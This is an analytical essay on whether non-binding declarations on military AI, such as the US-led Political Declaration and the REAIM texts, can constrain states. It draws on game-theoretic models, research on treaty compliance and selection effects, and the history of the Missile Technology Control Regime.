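# Whether non-binding political declarations can constrain military AI development

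## What are the declarations on military AI, and what do they ask?

A political declaration is a published text in which states set out shared intentions without creating legal duties. Since 2023, groups of governments have issued several on the military use of artificial intelligence. The best known is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the US-led Political Declaration), which the United States proposed in February 2023 and revised that November. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a text, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. A summit in Paris produced another declaration in February 2025. An older set of principles, from 2019, belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and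 decide by consensus. None of these texts provides for inspections or penalties.

### Declarations, treaties and other instruments

A treaty binds a state that has consented to it in a legally recognised form, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and ratification often needs a vote in the national legislature. The other parties can then treat a violation as a breach of international law, and a party that wants to leave normally has to give notice under a withdrawal clause. By contrast, a foreign ministry can endorse a political declaration by adding the country's name to a list, and a later government can drop the commitment without notifying anybody. Breaking the commitment may embarrass a government, but it is not in itself unlawful. States that back a declaration are therefore called "endorsing states" rather than "parties" or "signatories", which are treaty terms.

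Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, confirm that the US-led text neither adds to nor alters the legal obligations of the states that endorse it. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the declaration, so the commentary is good evidence of what the US government meant by it. Existing obligations remain in force, so a state that deliberately attacks civilians with an AI-guided weapon breaks the law of war whether or not it has endorsed a declaration.

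Political declarations are easy to confuse with other informal instruments. A supplier arrangement, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987 for missiles and drones, is an informal group of exporting states that apply agreed export rules through their national laws. The arrangement places no legal duty on its members, but a company that ships a controlled item without a licence can face prosecution at home. A moratorium is a state's voluntary suspension of an activity, which it can end at will. ECNL's *Open letter* (2023), which nine civil-society organisations signed after the first REAIM summit, urged the Dutch government to adopt one immediately by halting the development of military AI systems. A confidence-building measure, such as notification, data exchange or a hotline, reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. States can include such measures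 in a political declaration, as they did in the REAIM text of 2026.

### What military AI covers

Most military AI is not a weapon. Steene and Jenks use the term "military AI capabilities" for everything from payroll, accounting and the promotion of personnel to the analysis of surveillance data and weapons. AI-enabled decision support systems are closer to the fighting and help staff with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, date the diplomatic interest in such tools to 2023 and mention their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. A targeting tool may propose a target, but a person still decides whether to attack it, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

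International humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that governs the conduct of hostilities, applies to military AI. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. States accept that these rules cover autonomous weapons but disagree about what the rules require of the people involved. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that Austria and Pakistan believe existing law implicitly requires human control and judgment, while the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply.

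### The CCW's guiding principles of 2019

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 through a group of governmental experts. In 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it removed the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the treaty's parties adopted the list that November. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* reprints the principles in full. They state that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, and that the weapons operate within a responsible chain of command. States should carry out legal reviews, protect the systems against hacking and theft, and make risk assessment part of design and testing. The eleventh principle says that human–machine interaction should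 ensure lawful use, and that the interaction depends on the operational context and the weapon. The group left open how much interaction is enough. It had little choice, because the US delegation insisted on removing even "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report.

*Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews, assesses the list paragraph by paragraph. Richard Moyes, who wrote it, found that the statement on humanitarian law adds nothing, because no state had argued the contrary, and that the statement on legal reviews repeats an existing treaty duty. He saw some use in the affirmation that machines cannot bear accountability. He also found the principle on risk assessment promising, because states accepted it for any weapon and without tying it to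 a treaty. Article 36 campaigns on weapons and wanted more from Geneva, but the wording supports its main complaint, since the principles are meant to "guide the continued work of the Group", without prejudice to what later talks may produce.

The label "political declaration" reveals little about a document's content. France and Germany presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration and promoted them through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. Moyes observed that this let both governments argue they had delivered the declaration they had earlier said they would work for, though the wording of the principles had not changed. In September 2026 the CCW states reached consensus on another non-binding document, according to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

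### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States invited other governments to adopt practices that it had already ordered at home. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal note, traces the declaration to the Defense Department's 2020 AI principles, to NATO's similar principles, and to a wider "responsible AI" approach that is meant to facilitate military AI within limits, not prohibit it. That approach also produced Directive 3000.09, the department's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Steene and Jenks show that the declaration's measure on bias follows a Pentagon principle almost word for word, and their example of senior oversight is the review that the directive already requires.

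The November 2023 version contains ten measures, lettered A to J. The comparison below is based on their wording and on Steene and Jenks's commentary.

| What the measure asks | Limit on a capability, or a procedure? | Could an outsider observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles | Procedure | In part: a published policy is visible, daily practice is not |
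| B. States take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Procedure | Only the existence of a review process, if the state discloses it |
| C. Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | Procedure | In part: the rule may be public, the individual decisions rarely are |
| D. States take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Procedure | No, short of access to data and test results |
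| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Procedure | No |
| F. Methods, data, design and documentation are transparent to the state's own defence personnel, who can audit them | Procedure | No: the audit is internal |
| G. Those who use a system, or approve its use, have the training to understand its limits | Procedure | In part: course requirements may be public, actual understanding is not |
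| H. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers design it for them | Mostly procedure: it ties a system to a purpose, but the state picks the purpose | Only if the state publishes the intended use |
| I. Testing is appropriate and rigorous throughout a system's life, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | Procedure | Testing policy perhaps, results hardly ever |
| J. Safeguards reduce the risk of failure, for example the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | Nearest to a capability rule: it calls for safety features but forbids no function | Rarely, unless a failure in use exposes a missing safeguard |

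Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility on the grounds that the same measures have to cover both a payroll program and a missile, so testing should be more rigorous and safeguards stronger when failure would have worse consequences. This is a sensible engineering rule, but it lets each government decide what its own systems require and gives other governments no standard for judging the result. According to the commentary on measure F, the drafters did not intend anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to audit its systems.

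Endorsing states undertake to implement the ten measures, keep talking to one another and promote the measures elsewhere. They also undertake to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. This reporting promise is probably the most useful line in the document for an outside observer, since it is the only one under which a state owes the public anything. Each state again judges what information is appropriate.

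### What disappeared between February and November 2023

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points of the February version, and the November text is considerably looser. In February states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. The November measure omits "publish", though the reporting promise partly makes up for this. "Appropriate care" had included "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09 that the revision cut. The revision also cut a line on applying the practices to exports of military AI. In February states were to engineer their systems so that operators could disengage or deactivate them, but in November this ability was only one example of a possible safeguard. The revision strengthened a few measures, including the one on training, which now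 covers automation bias, the tendency of people to over-trust a machine's recommendation.

The largest cut was the February text's commitment that humans would stay involved in, and in control of, every step "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, traces that wording to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued in 2022. The November version has no nuclear clause. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from a Washington think tank, notes the removal and urges the United States to "push for consensus" on the missing norms, which suggests that states had struggled to agree on them. It also records that no other state had publicly joined the February version, whereas more than fifty countries had signed on to the revised one by March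 2024. This is consistent with Washington having traded content for endorsements, but does not establish it, because so many other passages changed at the same time.

The deleted nuclear clause was the only one of the twelve original points that named a specific military function and called for human involvement in it. The others applied to military AI in general or to whatever uses a state considered high-consequence.

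The idea survived elsewhere. States put nearly identical words into the 2024 REAIM text. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Congress wrote a version of the idea into the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly has since demanded human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

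### The REAIM texts and the Paris declaration

The REAIM documents address companies, universities and civil society as well as states. The first of them, the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), is the weakest. Its twenty-five paragraphs mostly use verbs such as "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". The participants undertake to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, which is almost the only item whose completion anyone could later check. Paragraph 8 raises the danger of adopting AI prematurely but also, oddly for a text about restraint, the worry that a state that fails to adopt it in time may find itself at a military disadvantage.

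REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), better known as the Blueprint for Action, is more specific about where the risks lie. It lists AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare as uses that may deserve particular attention. It includes the nuclear language and a principle that states should maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. However, it commits only to further discussion of testing, oversight and accountability. Point 12 adds that efforts on responsible AI "do not hamper" research, development, experimentation and innovation.

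The Pathways to Action of 2026 moved REAIM from principles to administrative practice. The text recommends that states write testing requirements into procurement, tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and appoint a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also recommends that decision support systems support human judgement rather than replace it. The confidence-building measures include sharing information on national policies and methods of legal review, possible visits to facilities, and crisis-communication arrangements. Much of this is more concrete than anything in the US-led Political Declaration, and an outsider could at least check whether a state has a focal point. But the measures are heavily qualified. States share information "where consistent with national security", arrange visits "where feasible",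 and need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment. This text, too, omits the nuclear clause. Neither the United States nor China joined it at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

The Paris declaration of February 2025 is narrower. It covers human control in AI-enabled weapon systems, which excludes uses such as payroll and logistics. Its title includes the phrase "human control", which the US delegation had kept out of the CCW report in 2019. EU (2025), a statement to a European security forum, described the declaration as recalling commitments under humanitarian law and promoting "ambitious principles", and counted 27 endorsing countries. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, gives a less favourable assessment. Romansky, an analyst who spoke at a military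 event alongside the summit, judged that the document specified priorities and commitments without establishing "concrete and immediate governance measures".

### No ceiling on systems

The declarations do not cap the number of AI systems a state may field or ban any class of weapon that existing law allows. The EU statement of 2025 supports a much stronger approach to autonomous weapons than the declarations take. Under its two-tier approach, states would commit not to develop, produce or use any system that they cannot use in accordance with international law, and would regulate the rest. Some declarations explicitly protect development, as point 12 of the Seoul text does. The US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote lists preserving states' ability to "responsibly develop and use AI" among the goals of the US-led Political Declaration.

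Such a declaration can therefore constrain development only by changing how a state reviews, tests and uses the systems it has already decided to build. This is much less than arms control usually means, but it could still determine whether a particular weapon is developed or fielded. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials review autonomous weapon systems, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. At either stage they could withhold approval or send a design back for more testing. If a declaration leads a government to set up a similar review, the effect on its arsenal will depend on how often its officials reject designs or send them back.

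## How could a promise without legal force change what a state does?

No court can punish a government for breaking a political declaration. Most arms treaties are similar in practice, since international courts have no police and usually hear a dispute only if both states consent. Lipson (1991) starts from this similarity in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's collection *International Law and International Relations* (2007). The article treats agreements between states as a form of self-help, in which the parties themselves have to notice a breach and respond to it.

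A promise may affect a state's conduct without being law. It might help states coordinate, give each state a reason to match another's restraint, put reputations at stake, become part of a state's domestic rules, or give allies and the public a commitment to hold the government to. These mechanisms need different conditions, so a declaration that meets the conditions for one may not meet those for the others.

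### Why states choose informal promises

Lipson argues that governments may keep an agreement informal to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to renegotiate, or to agree quickly. Speed matters in arms control, where the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven and then failed to win the Senate's approval. By contrast, the US-led Political Declaration went from proposal to revised text in nine months.

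A non-binding declaration is a weaker promise than a treaty. Without a ratification debate, other governments learn little about how much support it has at home. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law and leave out monitoring, when promises between states are already hard to enforce. Lipson explains this partly by uncertainty. States are reluctant to make long, inflexible bargains when they cannot tell who will gain from them, and a new technology can turn a fair arms agreement into a bad one.

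Lipson thought that arms control mostly avoided this problem. Major weapons took years to build and each superpower could watch the other's programmes, so both could estimate how a limit would help or hurt them over the medium term. They generally wrote their agreements as treaties, with expiry dates so that the agreements covered only known weapons. Military AI meets neither condition well, because developers can change software quickly and outsiders can rarely see what it does. On Lipson's reasoning, states would probably begin with political declarations whether or not they were serious about restraint, so choosing a declaration over a treaty is poor evidence of bad faith. This reasoning is plausible but largely untested. Two decades after Lipson's article appeared, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of its insights.

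Such promises are usually called "soft law". Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise and that delegate appropriate authority to a third party, such as a court. An arrangement is softer if it is weaker in any of these respects. The US-led Political Declaration is weak in all three, but an arrangement can be weak in one and stronger in another. The REAIM text of 2026 is no more binding than its predecessors, yet its recommendation that states appoint a national focal point is fairly precise. Endorsing states could also ask an outside body to collect and compare their reports, which would add some delegation without creating any legal duty.

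### Coordination on a shared interest

A promise works most easily when states want the same outcome and lack only a common method. Suppose two armed forces need a way to reach each other in a crisis and must choose between two communication channels. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they choose the same channel and 0 if they do not. If an announcement leads each to expect the other to use the first channel, neither can gain by switching, so the promise needs no enforcement.

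The US–Soviet "Hot Line" agreement of 1963 comes close to a case of coordination. The crisis-communication arrangements in the 2026 REAIM text could work the same way, as could a common vocabulary for reporting incidents. But coordination cannot explain why a state would give up a weapon it wants. It also has little to do with measures such as training operators, which benefit a state whatever other states do. An army that trains its operators for its own reasons would probably do so without a declaration.

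### Reciprocity, and why detection matters more than law

Restraint in arms is harder, because each side may do best by arming while the other holds back. Political scientists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, lists arms levels among the subjects that earlier writers described this way.

Suppose two states have promised not to field a certain AI-enabled weapon. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 per period. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single period, each state would arm, because it gets more by arming whatever the other does.

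Repetition can change this. Let d, the discount factor, be the value that a state places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period; a patient state has a d close to 1. Suppose also that the victim discovers cheating after k periods and then arms for good. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which adds up to (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when

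3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5.

If discovery takes one period, d must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to about 0.84 if discovery takes four periods and about 0.93 if it takes ten. The condition depends on the speed of detection and how much a government values the future, not on the promise's legal form.

With annual periods and a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, restraint would survive a delay of up to thirteen years in discovering cheating. This estimate is too optimistic because the game assumes that thirteen years of secret advantage do no lasting damage. A hidden lead that could decide a war would make cheating much more attractive. A government that expects a war soon, or expects to lose office, has a lower discount factor. At 0.70, restraint fails if discovery takes even two years. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security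 Affairs* (1984) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who saw room for stable expectations between states "in economic matters, particularly".

Reciprocity has nevertheless supported restraint without a treaty in force. In 1981 the US State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the unratified SALT II treaty if the Soviet Union reciprocated, and both governments informally observed the treaty beyond the date on which it would have expired. There were disputes throughout, though SALT II at least defined what each side should look for. In 1985 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and reserved the right to a proportionate response.

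The military AI declarations mostly do not define cheating clearly enough for reciprocity to enforce them. When a text asks for "appropriate" testing, a rival cannot easily tell when a state has begun to cheat. Most of the measures also give states no reason to retaliate in kind. The United States would hardly stop testing its own software because China had stopped testing Chinese software. Reciprocity might support a future promise not to field a particular system, but it gives little support to promises about careful procedure.

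Retaliation is harder to use well when many states join. A state that drops its restraint to punish one violator also harms all the others that kept their word. It may also punish a violation that never happened. Lipson cites work by political scientists George Downs and David Rocke on how states with imperfect information can misread each other and begin a spiral of retaliation. Other states could easily mistake an autonomous weapon's malfunction for a broken promise. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier uses a formal model and finds that informal arrangements can last in mild prisoner's dilemmas where states also have outside options. This gives some reason to expect modest promises to last, but little reason to expect the same of demanding ones.

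### Reputation, where legal form comes back in

If a government breaks its word to one state, others may no longer want to make agreements with it. Lipson describes treaties, the most formal kind of promise, as a conventional way for a state to put more of its reputation at risk. Informal promises put less at risk, which is one of their attractions.

To add this to the game, suppose a state loses 5 points of reputation, once, when the other side discovers that it has broken a treaty, but loses nothing extra for breaking a declaration. The condition for the treaty then becomes d^k ≥ 2/(4 + 5(1 − d)).

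| Periods before discovery | Lowest d that sustains a declaration | Lowest d that sustains a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The extra penalty helps a great deal when a breach is discovered quickly and hardly at all when discovery is slow, because ten periods of gain outweigh a single penalty at the end of them. The size of the penalty is invented, and a much larger one would matter however long discovery took. Legal form and detection are still not simple substitutes, because a state's reputation can suffer only after somebody discovers the breach.

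Other governments must also agree that what they have found is a breach, and vague wording gives the accused state a defence. The state must then care about the agreements it might lose, and a government whose reputation is already poor has little to lose. Lipson adds that when war is close, states give more weight to the immediate gain from breaking a promise and less to the value of a good reputation in ten years' time. Reputation is therefore weakest as a constraint when war is near, which is when a promise about weapons would matter most.

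### Adoption into domestic rules

A promise becomes harder to ignore when officials write it into the rules that govern their own work. If a defence ministry turns a declaration's line on testing into a procurement requirement, a contractor whose system fails the test can lose the contract, and enforcement no longer depends on other states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, count domestic law among the ways of enforcing an international agreement, and point to how European Community law became part of its members' legal systems.

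Treaties have an advantage that depends little on courts. A ratification debate brings legislators, agencies and private groups into contact with an agreement, and Lipson argues that the resulting networks help to sustain it. Informal agreements skip this step, which can leave legislators unaware of them. After the Second World War, West European governments helped the United States to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was unpopular at home. The US Congress did not know of their help and passed a law to cut off aid to allies that failed to cooperate.

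The military AI declarations are public, so a legislature can read them, but an endorsement by the foreign ministry does not oblige the defence ministry to do anything. For a declaration to constrain the defence ministry through domestic rules, someone has to draft a rule that gives an official the power to delay or stop a project, the official needs a reason to use that power, and the rule has to survive a change of government.

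Some states may want to comply but lack the means. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of the legal scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise, attributed most treaty breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and events outside a government's control. This seems to fit a small state that endorses rigorous testing but employs no engineers who can carry it out. Training and technical help could change its conduct where threats could not.

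### Pressure from allies and the public

Allies can expect more from a promise than it legally requires. In 1906 the British foreign minister, Sir Edward Grey, feared that the agreements an earlier government had made with France had led the French to expect British support in a war. Grey wrote that the French "will never forgive us" if Britain disappointed them. An ally can also withhold something a government wants, such as intelligence, technology or a place in a joint operation.

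Strong states tend to put this kind of pressure on weaker ones. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, the postwar trade agreement. It could do so because other countries wanted access to the American market. No ally has comparable leverage over how the United States develops military AI.

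Allies do not always press for restraint. Lipson quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff on NATO's decision in the late 1970s to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, when "a perceived political necessity within the alliance" overrode doubts about the missiles' military value. Governments that want their forces to operate together could push a reluctant ally to adopt military AI sooner.

The public and campaign groups can criticise a government for failing to meet the standard published in a declaration. Abbott and Snidal treat such non-state actors as central participants in international legal arrangements alongside states. To be effective, these critics need information about what the armed forces are doing, the freedom to publish it, and an audience that can hurt the government politically. Domestic pressure may also favour breaking a promise. Downs and colleagues blame domestic interest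 groups for the most conspicuous violations of the GATT, and a defence contractor could similarly push a government to break a declaration.

### Compliance is not effect

If every endorsing state did everything a declaration asks, this would establish compliance but not that the declaration had an effect, because the states might have behaved the same way without it.

A "managerial school" of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion, because states choose their agreements and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to violate. Downs and colleagues compare these states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals and switches to easier music. The orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, so a school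 board member who counts only mistakes decides that rehearsals are a waste of money.

Researchers have proposed judging how demanding an agreement is by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Some famous arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was not building any. SALT II still allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent between signature and 1985.

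Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. In the game above, raising a lone cheater's payoff from 5 to 9 changes the condition to d^k ≥ 0.75, so a four-period delay requires a discount factor of 0.93 instead of 0.84. Downs and colleagues obtain a similar result for two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat of two periods of retaliation can support a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

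Treaty history fits the argument fairly well. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set demanding limits, and its parties broke them repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Rules on oil tankers show what can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978 an international limit on discharges at sea had little success. A new rule then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, which was easier than observing discharges at sea, and a tanker without the right certificate risked detention, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

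The authors admit that a few agreements do not fit their theory. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut conventional and strategic forces at the end of the Cold War were deep but had no enforcement provisions. The authors discount these cases because the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour was no guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because judging an agreement's depth always requires a guess about what would have happened without it.

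By this measure, the same declaration can be shallow for one state and deep for another. The US-led Political Declaration meant little change for the United States, because it followed the country's own rules. It meant more change for a government that had no policy on military AI, at least if that government took the declaration seriously.

### Selection: who joins, and when they change

If the states that join already behaved as they promise to, comparing members with non-members will exaggerate the effect of joining, a distortion called the selection effect. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, measured it using unusually good data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states undertake not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as those for imports. The data recorded whether each of up to 133 countries imposed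 restrictions in each year from 1967 to 1997.

Much of the improvement came before the commitment. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they did so. The IMF had encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation. Someone who only compared countries that had accepted the obligation with those that had not would still attribute the difference to it.

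Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates the decision to join and the later behaviour together. It allows for unmeasured causes of both, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that the ordinary method had found. In the first year after a country stopped restricting payments, the commitment still reduced the probability of new restrictions by 13 percentage points. After that its effect almost disappeared. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII serves mainly as a screen, because joining takes effort and markets can therefore use membership to identify governments that are likely to behave well.

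Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had put the effect at up to 27 points, disagreed. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that governments may change their conduct early because they are about to commit. They also found a statistical flaw in von Stein's model and traced much of the gap between the two estimates to other choices, such as how each study handled time. They then matched countries that joined with similar countries that did not, and estimated that commitment reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

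The reply makes it hard to maintain that the commitment had no effect. But the interval is wide, and Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. In a later review of research on treaty violations, Simmons described the available remedies for selection as "highly imperfect". Specialists had three decades of annual data on a binding obligation and still disagreed about whether its effect was modest or large, and no comparable record exists for military AI.

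A political declaration may not even be a good way to tell which states already intend to comply. Article VIII of the IMF's agreement sorted governments because the IMF expected them to remove most restrictions on international payments before accepting it. A foreign ministry can endorse a declaration on military AI without changing anything first, so an endorsement reveals less about the state's intentions.

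### An invented example

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 40 endorse a declaration that asks them to adopt a policy for reviewing new weapons. A few years later, 36 of the 40 (90 per cent) have such a policy, compared with 12 of the other 60 (20 per cent). The raw gap of 70 percentage points makes the declaration look very effective.

| | Endorsing states (40) | Other states (60) |
|---|---|---|
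| Had a policy before the declaration | 34 | 6 |
| Have a policy now | 36 | 12 |
| Adopted one, among states that lacked it | 2 of 6 | 6 of 54 |

The earlier figures undermine the result. Thirty-four of the endorsing states already had a policy before the declaration existed, so the gap was 75 points at that time, and it has since narrowed. The narrowing does not mean that the declaration did harm, because most endorsing states already had a policy and could not add to the count. A fairer comparison includes only the states that had no policy at the start. Of these, 2 of the 6 endorsing states adopted one (33 per cent), compared with 6 of the 54 others (11 per cent).

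That difference suggests an effect, but six states are too few to establish one. If endorsement made no difference and chance alone decided which eight of the sixty states adopted a policy, at least two of the six endorsing states would be among them about 18 per cent of the time. If only one endorsing state had adopted a policy, the rate among endorsing states would have been 17 per cent instead of 33. The two that adopted policies may also have planned them before they endorsed anything.

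### What would count as evidence of an effect

Evidence that a declaration has constrained a state should show that the state changed course after joining. Governments may act early to prepare to join, so the comparison should begin before the declaration was on offer, which for the US-led text means before February 2023. Continued restraint can also count as a change if the state was about to abandon it or if similar states abandoned theirs.

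The state should also have given up something it wanted to make the change, such as money, time or a weapon. Publishing a strategy that officials had already written requires almost no sacrifice. Cancelling a system after a failed review, or delaying it for another year of tests, is much better evidence that the promise had an effect. This requirement suits promises of restraint but not promises of coordination, because a crisis channel may be useful even if setting it up requires little sacrifice.

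States that endorsed the declaration can be compared with similar states that did not. If both groups changed just as much over the same period, a common cause such as a new technology or a recent war is a more likely explanation than the declaration. But the comparison can also understate the declaration's effect, because standards of conduct spread between armed forces, and a state that never endorsed the text may copy a neighbour that did. Researchers therefore need to find out where a non-endorsing state's new policy came from as well as when it appeared.

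## Did the voluntary missile export regime slow the spread of missiles?

Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a non-binding supplier arrangement for missiles and drones, in April 1987. It now has 35 members, and few non-binding arrangements have left as much evidence of their effects. The MTCR probably slowed the spread of ballistic missiles, mainly by making them harder and more expensive to build. It did much less to slow the spread of cruise missiles, and almost every programme cancellation that its supporters attribute to it also had other causes.

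### What the members promised

In the late 1970s, US officials noticed that Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were building rockets with parts and know-how from a few industrial countries, some of it from civilian suppliers. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, traces the American response to November 1982, when President Reagan directed US agencies to restrict this trade and to work with other supplier countries. The United States then negotiated with six allies and took about eighteen months to convince them that the controls had to cover space launchers, which use virtually the same technology as ballistic missiles.

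The strictest rules apply to any missile, space rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account by Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, of how a Pentagon working group settled on these figures in June 1983. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to appear. Planners there would want to place launchers well behind the front line and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

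Countries can disagree about whether a missile exceeds the regime's range and payload limits, because a missile can fly further with a lighter warhead. China maintained that its M-11, with a range of 280 kilometres, fell below the threshold. American officials replied that with a smaller warhead it would fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry more than 500 kilograms. In 1994 China accepted that missiles should be judged by their inherent capability rather than their advertised range.

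Category I covers missiles above the threshold and major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Members apply a "strong presumption" of denial to these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may approve one on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances about resale. They have also agreed not to export factories for Category I items, since a factory could make the buyer a new supplier.

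Category II is a longer list of parts and materials, such as propellants and navigation equipment, many of which also have civilian uses. Governments decide on these exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that the item will end up in a weapon. In 1993 the members extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that the exporting government believes the buyer intends to use to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

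Under a "no-undercut" rule, once a member reports that it has denied an export licence, the others agree to consult it before exporting a similar item. This reduces the temptation to sell what a competitor has refused to sell or, in prisoner's dilemma terms, the gain from defecting alone.

The MTCR has no inspectors or penalties of its own, and the US Congress thought that enforcement through national laws alone was too weak. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on American or foreign companies that take part in trade the MTCR prohibits. The first Bush administration opposed the law to keep its diplomatic flexibility, then used it to extract pledges from Israel, China and Russia. The law exempts exports that another member government has authorised, unless somebody obtained the authorisation by fraud, so it put pressure on outsiders and smugglers but not on members that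 chose to license dangerous sales.

### Condor II, Brazil and South Africa

The promise alone changed little at first. In the winter of 1987–88, months after the announcement, it emerged that numerous West European firms, some of them in member countries, were supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina called it a satellite launcher, but American intelligence concluded in July 1988 that the ultimate goal was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Members had not brought their own export offices into line, and when they later compared their control lists, they found they were not consistently controlling the same items. Even in Washington, a Pentagon official complained in January 1989 of having spent two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control rocket propellant mixers.

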